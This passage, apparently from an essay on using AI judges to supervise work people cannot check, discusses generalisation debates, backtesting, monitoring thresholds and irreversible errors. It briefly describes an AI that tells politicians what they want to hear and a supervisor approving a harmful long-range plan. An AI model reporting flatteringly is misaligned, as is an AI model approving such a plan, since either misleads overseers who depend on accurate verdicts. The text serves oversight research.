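Labels are easiest to get for work that people can check, such as mathematics with an answer key, but developers most want AI supervisors for work that people cannot check, such as judging plans to make the next generation of AI safe. In the discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, a commenter sums up Clymer's plan as training AIs on easily verifiable tasks and hoping that their good performance carries over to this problem. The objection is that success on easily verifiable tasks gives no clear reason to expect success on tasks people cannot check.

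Clymer answers that ability must carry over somehow, since an AI that can do only short, checkable tasks is not yet catastrophically dangerous. He thinks the harder question is whether the AI will report what it has found. An AI might know a lot about the effects of the minimum wage and still tell politicians what they want to hear, because it learned to make its reasoning look good to people. He believes truthfulness will carry over to harder tasks if the AI starts out without being badly misaligned and can stay that way. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* similarly holds that models should behave well for the right reasons, but a backtest records only the supervisor's verdicts, not its reasons for them.

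In another version of the objection, the supervisor can evaluate plans that reach one day ahead. The planner, the model that writes the plans, then becomes able to plan years ahead. The planner proposes something that will go badly in the third year, and the supervisor approves it.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has questioned this story by asking why the process that gave the planner its new ability would not also improve the supervisor. The planner must have gained that ability without spending years on each trial, perhaps by learning to reason step by step and then taking more steps. In the setup he has in mind, the planner and the supervisor are parts of one model and learn from the same data. He does see a possible failure, in which the planner relies on something the supervisor's answers leave out.

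Christiano's question is a good reply to anyone who simply assumes that planners will outgrow supervisors, but a frozen judge can still fall behind because it gets no new data while developers keep improving the generators. Singh and colleagues' old judges were frozen, and they all did worse on answers from stronger generators. If a company plans to train its judge and generator together, a backtest of a frozen judge may underestimate how well the judge will keep up, so the company should backtest the joint training.

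Clymer also suggested moving from checkable to uncheckable work in small steps. In his example, an AI that simulates three months of an expert's work helps to create and check one that simulates six months, which does the same for twelve months, and so on up to decades. Each step would require only a small generalisation. A critic in the same discussion replied that several people with three months each often cannot replace one person with six, because some work has to happen in sequence and much is lost at each handover. The critic added that the research organisation Ought had tried roughly this and failed. Clymer accepted that the scheme was probably far from the best one and said he had meant it only as an illustration.

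Redwood Research proposes measuring the generalisation instead of assuming it. Developers would vary how difficult the training tasks are to check, how long they take and how good the oversight is, then plot performance on harder and longer tasks. For example, a company could train a judge on labels for one-day tasks and pay experts to label its verdicts on tasks lasting a week and a month. If accuracy fell from 84% on one-day tasks to 82% on week-long tasks and 79% on month-long tasks, the company could extrapolate to longer tasks. This extrapolation has all the difficulties of extending a curve plotted against elapsed time.

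Redwood does not think length is the main difficulty, because an AI working 50 times as fast as a person could finish several person-years of work in a test lasting weeks. But the test has no labels until someone checks the result. In a subject such as philosophy, that might take people many months or years, because checking the work requires almost as much understanding as doing it.

### Relying on a judge for a limited time

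A company that cannot establish all six premises for the indefinite future may still have enough evidence to rely on the supervisor for a few months. The invented judge scored 86% at its cutoff and 81% a year later. If the company requires 78% accuracy, the three curves fitted to the judge's scores give different dates for replacing it.

| Curve | Months after the cutoff when accuracy reaches 78% |
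|---|---|
| Straight line | 18.8 |
| Decay towards 50% | 20.2 |
| Decay towards 76% | 27.9 |

The company does not know which curve is right, so it should plan around the earliest date, 18.8 months. It also needs a margin for sampling error. With 1,000 pairs at each of the five test dates, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the straight line falls to 78% at about 13.7 months, so the company could rely on the judge for less than two months after its latest test. With 4,000 pairs at each date, the lower end would not fall to 78% until about 15.7 months.

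None of the three curves includes faster progress in generators. In the earlier example, the judge lost accuracy in proportion to generators' capability, which began to rise almost twice as fast. The judge's accuracy would then fall to 78% at about 15.8 months, three months before the earliest date in the table but still after the 13.7-month limit.

Until it reaches the limit, the company should keep labelling a random sample of new cases. Suppose it labels 400 pairs a month and stops using the judge if the judge's accuracy on them is below 78%. If the judge's true accuracy has suddenly dropped to 70%, the company will almost certainly stop using it after the next sample. If true accuracy is 76%, the company has about an 83% chance of stopping in a given month. If it is still 80%, the company has about a 16% chance of stopping unnecessarily.

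This rule keeps the judge in use until the evidence goes against it. A more cautious company could require each sample to show, with 95% confidence, that accuracy is at least 78%. With 400 pairs, the judge would have to score about 81.4%, which it would probably fail to do even if its true accuracy were 80%. With 1,600 pairs, it would need about 79.7%. Being this confident in the judge therefore takes a lot of human labelling, which reduces the saving from using it.

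When the time runs out, the company can refresh the judge and backtest the replacement.

### Errors that cannot be undone

Fresh checks work for ordinary drift because it causes many errors and people can correct them. Suppose the judge handles 10,000 cases a month and its accuracy falls to 76%, two points below the requirement. It will then give about 200 more wrong verdicts a month than the company was willing to accept. A sample is likely to reveal the fall within a month or two, and people can then review the recent cases and replace the judge.

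Monthly sampling is less useful for catching rare, irreversible errors. Suppose that one verdict in 10,000 approves an action that does permanent damage, such as releasing a dangerous model that others can copy. The month's 10,000 cases would have a 63% chance of including at least one such error, but a sample of 400 would have only about a 4% chance. The company would probably learn of the problem from the damage itself. These errors would lower the judge's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

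A larger backtest is not a practical solution. To keep the chance of a permanent error below 1% over 10,000 cases, the error rate would have to be about one in a million. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take about three million independent cases without such an error. If the dangerous action has never happened before, there may be no suitable cases to test.

Redwood Research wants AIs to keep reassessing whether people's deference to them is going well, and to bring people back in if that seems better than the alternatives. This could limit the damage from a gradual decline, as long as some people still understand the work well enough to take over. It cannot undo permanent harm, and an AI with poor judgment may not recognise that it should stop.

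A company can still use the judge for ordinary cases and require human approval for irreversible ones. The company should identify the irreversible cases by a fixed rule, such as one covering any release of a model's weights or any deletion of data without a backup, because a judge that misjudges an action may also misjudge whether it needs approval. The company can also make some actions reversible, for example by giving a new model to a few users first, so that an error is more likely to show up while people can still correct it.
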